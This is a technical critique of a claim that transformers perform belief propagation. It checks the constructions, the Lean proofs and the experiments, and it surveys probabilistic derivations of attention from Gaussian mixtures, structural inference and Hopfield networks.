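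This defence doesn't cover edges that differ between layers for the same text. Each layer has its own query and key matrices, so a transformer with $L$ layers performs one round on each of $L$ graphs, whereas BP performs $L$ rounds on one. Suppose the first layer has only an edge from $B$ to $C$, and the second only an edge from $A$ to $B$. $A$'s evidence never reaches $C$, though two rounds of BP on a graph with both edges would have carried it there. The result about the Bethe free energy doesn't apply either, since it concerns messages that have stopped changing on one graph.

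Using the same weights in every layer would fix part of this. The factors would then be the same in each round, but the edges could still change, because the queries and keys depend on a stream that each layer modifies. Suppose the stream has one number per position, 1 at the first and 2 at the second, and the model has no FFN or normalisation, only a single head whose query, key, value and output weights all equal 1. In the first layer, the second position gives the first a weight of 0.119. The layer then changes the two numbers to 2 and 3.88, and in the next layer the same edge has a weight of 0.0007.

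The edges also stay fixed only if the attention scores depend solely on entries that no layer changes, such as labels for the variables. Coppola uses such labels when he builds a transformer for a declared graph. With tied weights and fixed labels, the layers repeat one operation on one graph, but we would still have to show that the operation is BP and that the graph has factor tables. An arbitrary trained transformer has neither tied weights nor, in general, fixed labels.

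The title's word "Bayesian" also doesn't clearly fit $G(W)$, which is a factor graph. If positions can attend in both directions, its edges can form cycles, which a Bayesian network doesn't allow. In a language model, the edges run from earlier positions to later ones, apart from each position's edge to itself, so we could try reading each sigmoid as a conditional probability given the parents. This gives one of Neal's sigmoid belief networks, but a forward pass generally computes its marginals incorrectly.

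Knowing only that a model is a sigmoid belief network also tells us very little about it. *Deep belief networks are exact* (Smirnov, 2026) proves that a sigmoid belief network with finite weights can represent any strictly positive distribution over $n$ binary variables exactly. Sutskever and Hinton had shown only that it could come arbitrarily close. So unless we specify the network's size, structure or weights, we can't rule out any strictly positive distribution.

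### The distance to current language models

Even if the theorem were sound for its own simplified layer, it wouldn't cover the models people use. Current language models don't use sigmoid FFNs, and the small transformer that Coppola trained on two-variable factor graphs used ReLU instead. He acknowledges that the transformer's internal values therefore need not correspond to the quantities in BP, but argues that ReLU is still compatible with a probabilistic reading because its outputs are never negative and could serve as unnormalised probabilities.

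That argument covers only the hidden neurons. The FFN's output matrix has positive and negative entries, so the values it adds to the residual stream can have either sign. Li and colleagues are more careful, noting that their Bayesian-network argument fails if activations can exceed 1, and that the undirected version can extend to other non-negative activations only with proper normalisation.

Layer normalisation in a transformer is a different operation, and it can distort beliefs. Suppose three entries of the stream hold the log-odds 2, 0 and 1 for three separate propositions. Normalising them, before any learned scale and shift, gives 1.22, −1.22 and 0. The second proposition's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.23 and the third's from 0.73 to 0.5, without any new evidence about either. A designer could avoid this by storing extra entries that keep the mean and standard deviation constant,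 but arbitrary weights don't guarantee this.

$G(W)$ is also much smaller than a real model. It has one belief per position and factors that combine two sources of evidence, while a real model has up to tens of thousands of numbers at each position, and a neuron can read all of them. Coppola's recipe doesn't determine which of these numbers is relevant or which proposition it concerns. A real layer also has many heads with different attention patterns, so it would define many sets of edges at once. We could enlarge the graph to include every number, neuron and head, but it would then be hard to distinguish from the transformer's own computational graph, which exists for every network and needs no probabilistic interpretation.

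### Does every system implement every computation?

Philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces the "triviality" arguments to Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. In a simple version, a rock passes through three states, and a program passes through the states $A$, $B$ and $A$. If we label the rock's first and third states $A$ and its second state $B$, the rock has run the program. If there are no limits on the labelling, we can do the same for other programs, so the claim that the rock computes something is empty.

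The usual response is to require that the labelling also cover what the system would have done from other states or with other inputs, and that it reflect the program's division into parts. David Chalmers proposed such a standard in 1996. His combinatorial state automata divide the state of a computation into components. The physical system has to realise each component, and a rock with three labels falls far short of that.

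But the 2025 paper contains a stronger triviality result. Under minimal conditions, every neural network implements every algorithm if there are no constraints on how we translate between the network's states and the algorithm's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a similar theorem and tested how easily such translations can be learned. One of their tasks used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They took a simple algorithm for the task and trained a flexible, non-linear map to locate the algorithm's intermediate variable in a language model's activations. They then copied the supposed variable from one sentence's run into another's and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted.

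A powerful map found a match every time, even in models with random weights that couldn't do the task. The theorem suggests why this is possible. If a layer preserves enough information about the input, a powerful map can compute the variable's value itself and translate any change back into activations that produce the desired output. When the maps were restricted to linear ones, the result depended on what the network had learned, and the match was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

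Coppola matches activations to beliefs directly, rather than through an unrestricted labelling, and the match holds for every input. It also survives interventions, since changing a number in the transformer changes the supposed BP computation in the same way, because they are the same computation. $G(W)$ could therefore pass tests designed to exclude Putnam's rock. But while Coppola keeps the labels fixed, he chooses the graph, and the meaning of "weighted BP", to suit the transformer. Restricting the labels does not limit that choice, because it only rules out Putnam's method of keeping the program fixed and choosing labels to suit the rock.

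### What a non-trivial theorem would need

A theorem with real content would have to fix the target first. At a minimum, it would need to do the following:

- Specify the variables and the factor tables without using the transformer's outputs. If the tables depend on the input, the rule for this has to be part of the specification.
- Identify which activations hold which messages or beliefs, using a simple map that stays the same for all inputs.
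- Show that successive layers follow the standard BP rules on one graph, including the exclusions, or else derive a modified rule and explain what it approximates.
- Bound the difference between the transformer's beliefs and the true marginals, at least for some class of graphs.

Such a theorem would be false for most weights. Coppola's own results suggest this too, since he separately claims that a sigmoid transformer computes exact posteriors on the kind of declared graph he studies only if $w_0=w_1=1$, $b=0$ and its attention selects the right neighbours. The infinite tree of Li and colleagues comes closer to a theorem for all weights, but it leaves out attention.

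Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, presents a formal proof of a conditional claim, that transformers perform exact posterior inference when their internal updates satisfy a "Bayes joint-distribution condition". This improves on a claim about all transformers because it allows for some that don't perform inference. But the result then depends mostly on the condition, and someone would have to show that a particular trained model meets it.

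Experiments can also fix the target in advance by generating the training data from a known model. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers on data with a known hidden structure and found that a linear map could predict BP's messages from their layers. The match was better for one setting of the data than for another. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, the data came from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes over time and produces the visible symbols. The evidence pointed to a parallel and only partial form of Bayesian updating, shaped by the limits of the architecture. Comparing the transformer with $G(W)$ could not reveal this shortfall, because a transformer that updates only partially still matches its own implicit graph perfectly.

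## Can a transformer be built to run exact belief propagation?

The graph $G(W)$ is derived from the transformer's weights, so it matches them by construction. Conversely, Coppola also claims that for any factor graph specified in advance, there are weights with which one transformer layer performs exactly one round of BP, and that on a tree, enough layers give the exact marginals. This claim is testable because the graph and its tables determine the right answers before the transformer runs. His published construction fails on very small examples, and a modified version works only approximately.

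### The eight-number token

Coppola gives each node of the factor graph its own token, so variables and factors both have one. A token holds eight numbers:

- entry 0 is the node's current belief, which starts at 0.5
- entries 1 to 4 are the factor table, $f_{00}$, $f_{01}$, $f_{10}$ and $f_{11}$
- entry 5 is 0 for a variable and 1 for a factor
- entry 6 is the node's own index, scaled to lie between 0 and 1
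- entry 7 is the index of a neighbour, on the same scale.

In each layer, two attention heads fetch the beliefs $m_0$ and $m_1$ of the node's two neighbours and put them in two scratch entries of the residual stream. The FFN then computes

$$\sigma(\mathrm{logit}\,m_0+\mathrm{logit}\,m_1)$$

and writes the result to entry 0. Every position can attend to every other, so the restriction to earlier positions in language models doesn't apply here.

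His running example has three propositions: Jack likes Jill (probability 0.8), Jill likes Jack (probability 0.4), and they date. The attention heads copy 0.8 and 0.4 to the third token, and the FFN returns 0.727 as the probability that they date.

### Fetching two beliefs

Coppola's paper doesn't contain the checks that follow. They need only the definitions of a transformer layer and of BP.

Some of the problems with the attention step look like mistakes in the write-up. The printed weights for the first head compare entry 1 of the two tokens, which is $f_{00}$ rather than an index. The scratch entries, 4 and 5, already hold $f_{11}$ and the node type. Because a head adds its output to the residual stream, a fetched belief of 0.8 would turn an $f_{11}$ of 0.6 into 1.4. The token also has room for only one neighbour's index, but the two heads must attend to two different neighbours. A longer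 token would fix all of these problems.

The matching rule needs a bigger change. Each head multiplies one number from the query token by one number from the key token, and Coppola says that this score peaks where the two match. Take five nodes with the indices 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and a query of 0.5, which should match the node at 0.5. The scores are 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, so the node at 1 scores highest. The same happens for every positive query, and larger weights only concentrate more of the head's attention on the wrong node.

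A head can look up an index if it has two numbers to work with. Let the query for index $q$ be $(2q,-1)$ and the key of node $k$ be $(k,k^2)$. The score is then

$$2qk-k^2=q^2-(q-k)^2,$$

which is largest at $k=q$. If the indices are whole numbers and we multiply the scores by 10, each of the two nearest rivals scores 10 less than the right node, and together they receive about 0.00009 of the attention. That is close enough for most purposes. It's never zero, though, because softmax gives every position a positive weight, and Coppola's own supporting lemma only concerns the limit in which the weight concentrates on a single token. A theorem with an equals sign in it needs more than that.

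### Updating the belief

If the stream holds probabilities, the FFN can't compute the update exactly either. The hidden neurons of a sigmoid FFN have values between 0 and 1, so its output is bounded. Adding another sigmoid to the output wouldn't help, because its input would have to be the sum of two log-odds, which is unbounded.

Having the FFN produce the new probability directly doesn't help either. For beliefs of 0.001 and 0.999, the update gives 0.5. For 0.001 and 0.999999, it gives 0.999. One input has changed by less than 0.001, and the output by almost 0.5. Beliefs even closer to 0 and 1 can make the ratio of output change to input change arbitrarily large. An FFN with finite weights has a maximum slope, so it can't match the update everywhere. If all beliefs lie between 0.01 and 0.99, a wide enough FFN can get as close to the update as desired, but the result is still an approximation.

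A much larger error comes from the printed update rule, which never uses the factor table that the token stores in entries 1 to 4. In the two-variable example, the table entries are 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and the correct marginals are 0.40 and 0.45. Every token starts at 0.5, and $\sigma(\mathrm{logit}\,0.5+\mathrm{logit}\,0.5)$ is 0.5, so the beliefs stay at 0.5 at every layer, whatever the table contains.

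We can avoid this problem by choosing a factor that forces its two variables to be equal, since such a factor passes log-odds on unchanged. The rule still goes wrong, because it combines the neighbours' whole beliefs, including what came from the recipient. Consider a path of five nodes: a piece of evidence that stays at 0.8, the variable $A$, the equality factor, the variable $B$, and a neutral piece of evidence that stays at 0.5. The right answer is 0.8 for both variables. With everything else starting at 0.5, $A$ moves to 0.8 in the first round and to 0.941 in the third, as its own evidence comes back from the factor. It's still at 0.941 after four rounds, which is long enough for evidence to cross the whole tree, and it reaches 0.996 after five. The echo error therefore occurs even on a graph without cycles, where real BP is exact.

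The dating example has a different fault. Coppola describes attention as AND, because both beliefs have to be present before the FFN runs, and the FFN as OR, because it draws a conclusion from them. But 0.727 can't be the probability of either. If the premises, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4, are independent, AND gives 0.32 and OR gives 0.88. Even if they are dependent, the probability that both are true can't be above 0.4, and the probability that at least one is true can't be below 0.8.

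Adding log-odds would be appropriate for combining two independent witnesses' reports about whether Jack and Jill date. If we know nothing about Jill's feelings, her premise has probability 0.5, and the formula gives a date a probability of 0.8 based only on Jack's interest. The example instead needs a table giving the probability of a date for each combination of true and false premises. If they date exactly when both like each other, the probability of a date is 0.32.

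### Larger factors, trees and uniqueness

Two heads fetch only two beliefs, so a node with more than two neighbours needs another arrangement. Coppola argues that any factor over $k$ variables reduces exactly to factors over pairs, which requires $\lceil\log_2k\rceil$ times as many layers. The idea is sound for the two operations he considers. We can compute an AND of eight propositions in three steps by joining them in pairs, then joining the four results in pairs, then joining the last two. Sums of log-odds work the same way.

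A general factor doesn't break up like this. It has $2^k$ entries, and even the eight in the garden's table for wet grass don't fit in the token. One counterexample is a factor on three yes-or-no variables that is 1 when an even number of them are true and 0 otherwise. Any two of these variables are independent, yet any two determine the third. No tree of pairwise factors over yes-or-no variables can produce this distribution, even with extra hidden variables. In a tree, the three variables would have to be independent given the node where their paths meet. For each pair to be independent overall, at most one of the three could depend on that node, and then all three would be independent. An extra variable with four values would fix this, but its belief takes three numbers, and the token has room for one. The reduction therefore covers only graphs built from AND and log-odds sums, not "any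 factor graph" as stated in the theorem.

The tree corollary combines the single-layer claim with BP's exactness on trees. The step from one layer to many is valid, and the corollary fails only because the single-layer claim fails. The state as printed is also too small for BP. On a tree with $n$ nodes, BP tracks $2(n-1)$ messages, one in each direction along each of the $n-1$ edges, while the tokens hold $n$ beliefs.

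In his uniqueness theorem, Coppola claims that if a sigmoid transformer computes exact posteriors for all inputs on one of his declared graphs, its FFN must have $w_0=w_1=1$ and $b=0$, its attention must match indices in the way he describes, and its internal quantities must be those of BP. The part about the FFN is correct for the three-parameter rule $\sigma(w_0\,\mathrm{logit}\,m_0+w_1\,\mathrm{logit}\,m_1+b)$ when the target is the plain sum of the logits. Setting both beliefs to 0.5 forces $b=0$, and then setting only one of them to 0.5 forces the other's weight to be 1.

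But this rule already provides most of the answer. A real transformer's weights are never unique, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, we can double a head's query matrix and halve its key matrix, or reorder the FFN's neurons, without changing any output.

The internal quantities aren't unique either, at least if we may choose how to present the problem. Give each of the four table entries its own token, and let a head's score for the token with entry $f$ be $\log f$. The softmax turns these scores into $f$ divided by the sum of the entries. If the value is 1 for $f_{10}$ and $f_{11}$ and 0 for the other two, the head returns

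$$\frac{f_{10}+f_{11}}{f_{00}+f_{01}+f_{10}+f_{11}},$$

which is the exact marginal of the first variable, 0.40 in the running example. A single attention head has produced an exact posterior with finite weights, no FFN and no sum of log-odds. This head takes its input in a different form from Coppola's token, so it doesn't contradict the theorem in its narrowest reading. It does contradict his summary, that there is no other path through the architecture to exact posteriors.

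### What the Lean code assumes

Coppola describes all of these theorems as formally verified against standard mathematical axioms. The Hacker News commenter who examined the proof about $G(W)$ also counted the unproved assumptions in the Lean code. In Lean, an `axiom` is a statement that the system accepts without proof. A `sorry` marks a gap where a proof should be, and Lean prints a warning for it but not for an `axiom`.

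By the commenter's count, the repository that holds the constructive proof, `transformer-bp-lean`, has 22 axioms and 7 theorems. Five repositories together have 65 axioms, 5 `sorry` gaps and 149 theorems. The numbers matter less than what the axioms state. According to the commenter, they include these:

- the FFN computes the Bayesian update
- attention routes the neighbours' beliefs correctly
- BP converges, with a note in the code that this is "not provable in general"
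- the corollary that a transformer with these weights can't hallucinate.

If so, the formal proof assumes the central claims, and Lean has checked only that certain conclusions follow from them. Conditional theorems are common in mathematics, but their statements should include the conditions. These assumptions are also risky, because softmax attention doesn't return one neighbour's belief exactly and loopy BP doesn't always converge. If an axiom asserts something false about functions already defined, the system becomes inconsistent and Lean can derive any statement. Whether that has happened depends on the exact wording of each axiom.

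The `sorry` gaps seem less serious. The commenter reports that one of them is the statement that logit and sigmoid are inverses, which another of the repositories assumes as an axiom. This is easy to prove, since $\sigma(z)/(1-\sigma(z))=e^z$. The repository's instructions suggest searching the code for `sorry` to test completeness, but that search would miss every axiom. A better test is Lean's command `#print axioms`, which lists every unproved assumption a given theorem depends on.

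Commenters in the same discussion also could not find one of the paper's references. Coppola cites "Rethinking attention as belief propagation", by Jung, Kim and Choi, from the 2022 International Conference on Machine Learning, as the closest earlier result to his general theorem. One commenter found no trace of it elsewhere on the internet. Another searched the conference's papers and found nothing by these authors together. The nearest title was a paper about testing explanations of attention models. The proofs don't depend on the reference, but the paper defines its contribution partly by contrast with this result.

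### Coppola's experiments

Coppola trained the small transformer on two-variable graphs, using 2 layers, 2 heads and 32 numbers per token. He drew the table entries uniformly between 0.05 and 1 and made 50 passes through the training data. The average error was 0.00075, and the largest error in the four examples he prints was 0.0023. He reports the average error as a 99.3% improvement over a baseline, which implies a baseline error of about 0.107.

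Always answering 0.5 gives an error of roughly that size on such tables. The printed construction would also answer 0.5 on every one of these graphs. So the trained network can't be computing the printed update, and the experiment counts against the claim that training finds the construction's weights. The network also differs from the construction in its activation function (ReLU), depth and width, and Coppola doesn't report inspecting its weights or activations. The result does show that a very small transformer can learn to compute a ratio of four numbers to three decimal places, on tables similar to those it was trained on.

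His other experiment tested loopy BP on graphs with cycles. He generated 100 random graphs for each of five structures, which had three to six variables and one or two loops, and compared BP's marginals with exact ones computed by brute force. BP converged in all 500 trials, and its average error ranged from 0.0004 on a square to 0.0036 on the five-variable dating graph. He didn't use a transformer in these trials, so they are evidence about BP on small random graphs, not about whether a transformer runs it.

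### A version that works

Most of these faults disappear if the residual stream holds log-odds instead of probabilities, and if each token stands for a message instead of a node. For a factor table on two yes-or-no variables, define

$$J=\tfrac14\log\frac{f_{00}f_{11}}{f_{01}f_{10}},\qquad \alpha=\tfrac12\log\frac{f_{10}f_{11}}{f_{00}f_{01}},\qquad \beta=\tfrac12\log\frac{f_{01}f_{11}}{f_{00}f_{10}}.$$

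The coupling $J$ measures how strongly the two variables tend to agree, or to disagree if it is negative. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the table's separate preferences for the first and the second variable. If log-odds of $h$ arrive from the second variable, BP's message to the first is

$$\alpha+2\,\mathrm{artanh}\!\Big(\tanh J\,\tanh\frac{h+\beta}{2}\Big).$$

This is the standard factor rule in different notation. When the table has no bias toward either value of a variable, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero and only the artanh term remains.

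In the two-variable example, $\tanh J$ is 0.5, $\alpha$ is −0.405 and $\beta$ is 0. Without evidence, the message is −0.405, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.40. With evidence of 0.8 for the second variable, $h$ is 1.386 and the artanh term is 0.619, so the message is 0.214, which corresponds to the correct probability of 0.553.

A transformer layer can carry out this calculation using one token for each message from a variable to a neighbouring variable. Each token holds the labels of the two variables, the numbers $J$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the sender's own evidence, the current message and an empty scratch entry.

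1. Attention heads look up the messages that arrive at the sender from its other neighbours, skipping the recipient, and add them to the scratch entry.
2. In the same step, one more head attends to the token itself and subtracts the old message and the old scratch value, so that nothing from the previous round remains.
3. The FFN reads the scratch entry and the sender's evidence, applies the formula to their sum, and writes the new message.

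The exclusions now hold because each message has its own token and can have its own list of sources. Adding to the residual stream corrupted stored probabilities, but with log-odds, addition is the operation BP requires at a variable. Two lookup heads are enough if no variable has more than three neighbours. A variable with more neighbours can be split into copies that must be equal, and the pairwise reduction works in this case.

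The FFN still has to approximate the formula, but this is far easier than before. As $h$ grows in either direction, the artanh term levels off at $2J$ or $-2J$, so its curve is shaped much like a sigmoid. For the table in the example, one sigmoid neuron with suitable weights stays within 0.012 of the curve in log-odds for every $h$. For a coupling of 2, one neuron is off by up to 0.35, so stronger couplings need more neurons. If one network has to handle many tables, the FFN must also take $J$ as an input, which again makes it wider.

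Errors don't necessarily build up with depth. A small change in $h$ changes the message by at most $|\tanh J|$ times as much. Along a chain of links like the one in the example, each step therefore at least halves the error from the previous step and adds at most 0.012, so the total stays below 0.024 however long the chain is, ignoring the small error from softmax. If two branches join at every variable, their errors add before being halved, so the bound grows with the depth of the tree.

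The same factor of $\tanh J$ explains the good results in the loopy trials. With table entries drawn uniformly between 0.1 and 1, a typical coupling is about 0.29, and evidence that goes around a triangle comes back at roughly 2% of its strength. Coppola argues that real knowledge bases are similarly benign, with long loops and moderate factors. The loops may well be long, but a rule such as "all men are mortal" is nearly a logical implication, so a graph of such rules would contain much stronger links than his random tables.

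### How large does the network have to be?

It is unsurprising that some transformer can approximate BP, since a Turing machine can run BP and Coppola also claims that a transformer run repeatedly can simulate any Turing machine. A result is more informative if it gives the width and depth the network needs.

Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, prove a result of this kind for a model of images and captions. The model is a pair of trees with a shared root, which represents what an image and its caption have in common. The leaves of one tree are the parts of the image, the leaves of the other are the words of the caption, and only the leaves are observed. Each variable has $S$ possible values, each tree has $L$ levels, and each node has at most $m$ children.

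To judge whether a picture and a caption belong together, it's enough to compute the posterior of the root from each. BP does this with messages that only travel upward, one level at a time. The echo problem doesn't arise here because no messages have been sent down yet. Oko and colleagues show that one transformer block can approximate each step, so $L$ blocks can approximate the whole upward pass. The width of the residual stream grows in proportion to $SL$, and the width of the FFN layers grows roughly as $mSL^3$. Removing noise from an image, or predicting the next word of a caption, also requires downward messages, and for these tasks they use $2L+1$ layers.

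Their proof assumes that every table entry lies between $1/B$ and $B$ for some constant $B$. With yes-or-no variables, this keeps the log-odds of every message within $2\log B$ of zero, which is why a network of limited size can handle them. The assumption also rules out entries of zero, so the proof doesn't cover strictly logical rules like "they date only if both like each other". Their blocks differ from standard ones in that the FFN comes before attention and has many ReLU layers, whose number grows roughly with $L$. They say that an ordinary transformer could simulate these changes.

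The theorem covers learning as well as network size, and requires the number of training examples to be large compared with $S^2L^{11}m^2$, which for deep trees is far less than the number of leaves. Oko and colleagues' experiments used trees with 4 levels, 10 values and 3 children per node. These have only 81 leaves on each side, but the formula (without its constants and logarithms) gives 3.8 billion examples, and they trained on about 3.8 million. The bound shows how the difficulty scales, but it is much too loose to predict how many examples a particular network needs, as they more or less acknowledge when they say it isn't meant to be the tightest possible.

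They also tried to make a transformer follow BP by adding a term to the training loss that rewards this. With this guidance, a 5-layer network came very close to the best possible loss at matching images to captions. The same network without guidance didn't, and a 1-layer network did much worse. This result is better evidence than a proof with loose constants that a transformer of modest size can reach BP's accuracy. They don't conclude that ordinary trained networks run BP, and they leave that question to interpretability research.

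Other constructions differ in how many layers they need. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* specifies which messages each layer of a network holds, for data from a tree with $L$ levels. The network takes $2L-1$ steps to predict the next token, going up the tree and then down, and keeps the upward messages in the stream because the downward ones depend on them. If the shape of the tree never changes, a shortcut from Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaces the downward pass with a single final update, for a total of $L+1$ steps. With 4 levels, that is 5 steps instead of 7, on a tree whose longest path has 8 links. Coppola writes that the depth of a transformer is determined by the longest path in its factor graph. Standard BP needs no more rounds than there are links in that path to find every marginal, but a network that only has to predict one token can use fewer.

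The same paper also describes a construction by Zhao and colleagues (2023) for grammars, where the tree's shape varies from sentence to sentence and the network has to infer it. They showed that transformers similar to BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, can approximate the inside-outside algorithm, which computes the probability of each possible phrase in a sentence using an upward and a downward pass.

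## Can attention be derived from a graphical model?

Coppola starts with a transformer and assigns it a graph, $G(W)$. Other researchers have started with a probabilistic model, derived an inference step for it, and obtained a formula that resembles attention. This is a better test because the model and its posteriors are defined without reference to transformers. For a single attention head, the match can be exact. Derivations that try to cover whole layers are much looser, and a model built from one of them performs worse than ordinary transformers on larger datasets.

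### A mixture of Gaussians

Movellan and Gabbur (2020), in *Probabilistic Transformers*, treat attention as a lookup from an uncertain source. Position $i$ has a query $q$ and needs an unknown value $y$. A hidden variable $J$ determines which position supplies the answer. If the source is position $j$, the query is a noisy copy of that position's key $k_j$, and $y$ is a noisy copy of its value $v_j$. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, the joint distribution is

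$$p(J=j,\,q,\,y)=\pi_j\;\mathcal N\big(q;\,k_j,\tfrac1\alpha I\big)\;\mathcal N\big(y;\,v_j,\tfrac1\beta I\big),$$

where $\pi_j$ is the prior probability of source $j$, and larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ mean less noise. This is a small Bayesian network with arrows from $J$ to $q$ and from $J$ to $y$.

Softmax comes from Bayes' rule. The posterior for $J$ is one positive term divided by the sum of all such terms, and each term is an exponential because the noise is Gaussian. The exponent for the query expands to

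$$-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|q-k_j\|^2=\alpha\,q\cdot k_j-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|k_j\|^2-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\|q\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every source and cancels. The first term is attention's score if $\alpha=1/\sqrt d$. The middle term penalises long keys, which ordinary attention does not do, so the derivation has to remove it. Movellan and Gabbur cancel the penalty with a prior that favours long keys, $\pi_j\propto e^{\alpha\|k_j\|^2/2}$, with a similar factor for the values. *Improving Transformers with Probabilistic Attention Keys* (2021) instead keeps a uniform prior and assumes normalised queries and keys.

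Suppose three tokens have the one-dimensional keys 0, 1 and 2 and the values 0, 10 and 20, and the query is 1. Since $d=1$, the noise variance is also 1.

1. The likelihoods of the query, leaving out a shared constant, are $e^{-1/2}=0.607$, $1$ and $0.607$.
2. The prior is proportional to $e^{0}$, $e^{1/2}$ and $e^{2}$, which gives 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736.
3. The products are 0.060, 0.164 and 0.446. Dividing by their sum gives the posterior: 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.
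4. The average value under this posterior is $0.245\times10+0.665\times20$, or 15.75 before rounding the weights.

Ordinary attention computes the scores 0, 1 and 2, exponentiates them to 1, 2.718 and 7.389, and divides by their total of 11.107. The weights are again 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the output is 15.75.

Because of the prior, the third token gets two thirds of the weight even though the query is identical to the second token's key. With a uniform prior, the posterior would be 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274, and the output would be 10. One could defend the prior by supposing that key length in a trained model encodes how often a token is useful, but its only justification in the derivation is that it produces the right formula.

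Movellan and Gabbur also need to take a limit. They look for the most probable $y$ with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between computing the posterior for the source and updating the estimate of $y$. The posterior generally depends on the current estimate, so EM takes several rounds. In the example, with $\beta=0.01$ and an initial estimate of 0, the first round gives 15.75 and the second gives 19.2. A standard head computes its output once, which corresponds to letting $\beta$ go to zero, so that the noise around each value becomes infinitely wide.

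*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) avoids the limit by using the mean of $y$ instead of its most probable value. The mean is $\sum_j P(J=j\mid q)\,v_j$ for any noise width, provided the query carries no further information about $y$ once we know the source. The mixture treats keys and values as given, so the derivation still holds when a transformer computes them with separate matrices.

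Chedid's result holds for any finite keys, since we can always choose the prior to fit them, so it applies even to a head with random weights. It also applies when the Gaussian model fits the queries very poorly. If the query in the example were 10, it would lie eight standard deviations from the nearest key, but attention would still match the posterior and give the third token nearly all the weight. Bayes' rule only compares the sources with one another, so the match is no evidence that real queries scatter around keys as the model assumes. Measurements could provide such evidence, because the model implies a typical distance of about 23 between a query and its source's key when the keys have 64 dimensions.

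Chedid emphasises that even a correct posterior mean may not be enough to predict the next token. The mean minimises the expected squared error, but it discards information. In the example, an output of 10 could mean that the second token is certainly the source, or that the first and third are equally likely. The rest of the network can't distinguish these cases from this output alone, even if they require different next tokens.

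The mixture also suggests new operations. Movellan and Gabbur propose moving the keys towards the queries that select them, which standard transformers don't do. In the example, this would shift the third key from 2 to 1.60 under one natural setting. The 2020 paper contains no experiments, but *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (2021) uses the same kind of mixture to label image pixels with help from a person.

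### Uncertain edges

Singh and Buckley (2023), in *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference*, make the graph itself the unknown. Their model treats the token vectors $x$ as observed. For each position $i$, a hidden variable $\phi_i$ determines which position it has an edge to, with every option equally likely in advance. An edge from $i$ to $j$ contributes the factor $e^{q_i\cdot k_j}$, so up to terms that don't involve the edges,

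$$p(x,\phi)\propto\prod_i e^{\,q_i\cdot k_{\phi_i}},\qquad P(\phi_i=j\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j}}{\sum_l e^{\,q_i\cdot k_l}}.$$

Softmax is again Bayes' rule over a finite set of options. If position $i$ has an edge to $j$, the model predicts the value $W_Vx_j$. Averaging these predictions over the possible edges, weighted by each edge's probability, gives the output of an attention head. Singh and Buckley interpret the usual scaling by $\sqrt d$ as a change in the strength of the evidence relative to the prior, and positional encodings as changes to the prior over edges.

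For the three tokens above, the posterior over edges is again 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. This model needs no Gaussian noise and no prior that favours long keys, because the dot product is the logarithm of the edge's factor. Two different models therefore give the same computation, so we cannot tell from a head's output which of them, if either, it uses.

The uniform prior is slightly inconsistent with the formula, which divides by the same constant for every graph. With several queries, this makes some graphs more probable than others before we observe the tokens. Suppose each token is a single number with a standard Gaussian term, and each edge multiplies the joint density by $e^{0.5xx'}$. A graph in which two queries share a key is then about 6% more probable than one in which they use different keys. Normalising each graph separately would restore the uniform prior, but the edges would no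 longer be independent given the tokens, so separate softmaxes would no longer be exact.

Inference in this model produces the attention weights, but the value matrix comes from an assumption about how $y$ depends on the graph. Singh and Buckley say their account covers a single head in a single layer, and they leave multiple heads and layers to future work. For the FFN, they only speculate that ReLU might correspond to a prior in which each edge is present or absent independently.

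They used the model to derive two new kinds of attention and tested both. One follows edges for two steps, using the matrix $P+P^2$ in place of the attention matrix $P$. They hid a chain of three related items among noise and asked for a quantity that depended on the two items before the last. One layer of ordinary attention couldn't learn the task, while one two-step layer performed nearly as well as two ordinary layers. The other variant uses a prior that favours nearby tokens, and it widens its search only when necessary. It used fewer operations than ordinary attention when the relevant token was usually close or the vectors were large, and its training curves were similar. Both tests used small artificial problems, so it's unclear whether either change would help a language model.

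### Hopfield networks

Replacing an observed query with a hidden vector $z$ gives a different result. Singh and Buckley show that repeated inference about $z$ then recovers the modern Hopfield network of Ramsauer and colleagues. This is an associative memory, which stores patterns $x_j$ and retrieves one by repeatedly lowering an energy function. Its update is

$$z\leftarrow\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(z\cdot x_j)\,x_j.$$

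This resembles attention, except that the network averages the stored patterns directly, with no value matrix, and repeats the update until $z$ settles. For example, if the stored patterns are 0, 1 and 2 and $z$ starts at 1, the first update gives 1.58 and later updates bring it to about 1.82. An attention head updates only once, then applies its learned value and output matrices.

*A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* (Shim, 2022) obtains the same average by taking the gradient of $\log\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot\eta}$, where $\eta$ plays the role of the query. The sum is the normalising constant for a distribution over the stored points. Here too, the average is over the points themselves.

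### Word dependencies

The closest approach to a full stack of layers comes from Wu and Tu (2023), in *Probabilistic Transformer*. They began with a model of grammar, in which each word depends on another word in the sentence, as "red" depends on "car" in "a red car". Word $i$ has a hidden label $Z_i$, one of $d$ types, and a hidden pointer $H_i$ to the word it depends on. Given the words $w$, the distribution is

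$$p(Z,H\mid w)\propto\prod_i e^{S_{w_i,Z_i}}\;\prod_i e^{T_{Z_i,Z_{H_i}}}.$$

The matrix $S$ scores how well a label suits a word, and $T$ scores pairs of labels on linked words. The full model has several sets of pointers, each with its own $T$, and each set corresponds to an attention head.

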